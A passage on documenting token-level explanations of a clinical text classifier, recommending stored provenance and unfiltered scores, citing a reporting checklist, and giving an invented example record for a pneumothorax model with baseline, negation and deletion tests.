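The hospital should store every explanation with a record of how it was made and the unfiltered token scores, so that a developer can reconstruct what the clinician saw. Published studies often omit some of these details. Brankovic and colleagues offer a 14-item checklist for studies of explanations in clinical decision support. Researchers who follow it report the purpose and limitations of the explanations, how sensitive they are to design choices, and whether different methods agree on the direction of a variable's effect for each patient.

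For a single note, the record can be shorter. These entries continue the invented example:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Pneumothorax classifier 2.3, with its tokenizer and software versions |
| Text | Whole note, no truncation |
| Output | Logit for "pneumothorax present": +0.60 |
| Baseline and its output | [MASK] in every text position, special tokens unchanged: +0.40 |
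| Steps | 300; completeness gap of 0.003 logits |
| Merging rule | Signed sum over embedding entries, then over the pieces of each word |
| Negation rule | Hospital cue list 1.4; one summed score per phrase |
| Filters and scale | No signs removed; minor words combined, total 0.00; fixed scale in logits |
| Deletion test | "No pneumothorax" replaced with [MASK]: effect +0.30, score −0.70, marked |
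| Negation test | "No" replaced with "small": logit rises from +0.60 to +2.10 |
| Second baseline | Zero embedding: both phrase scores keep their signs |
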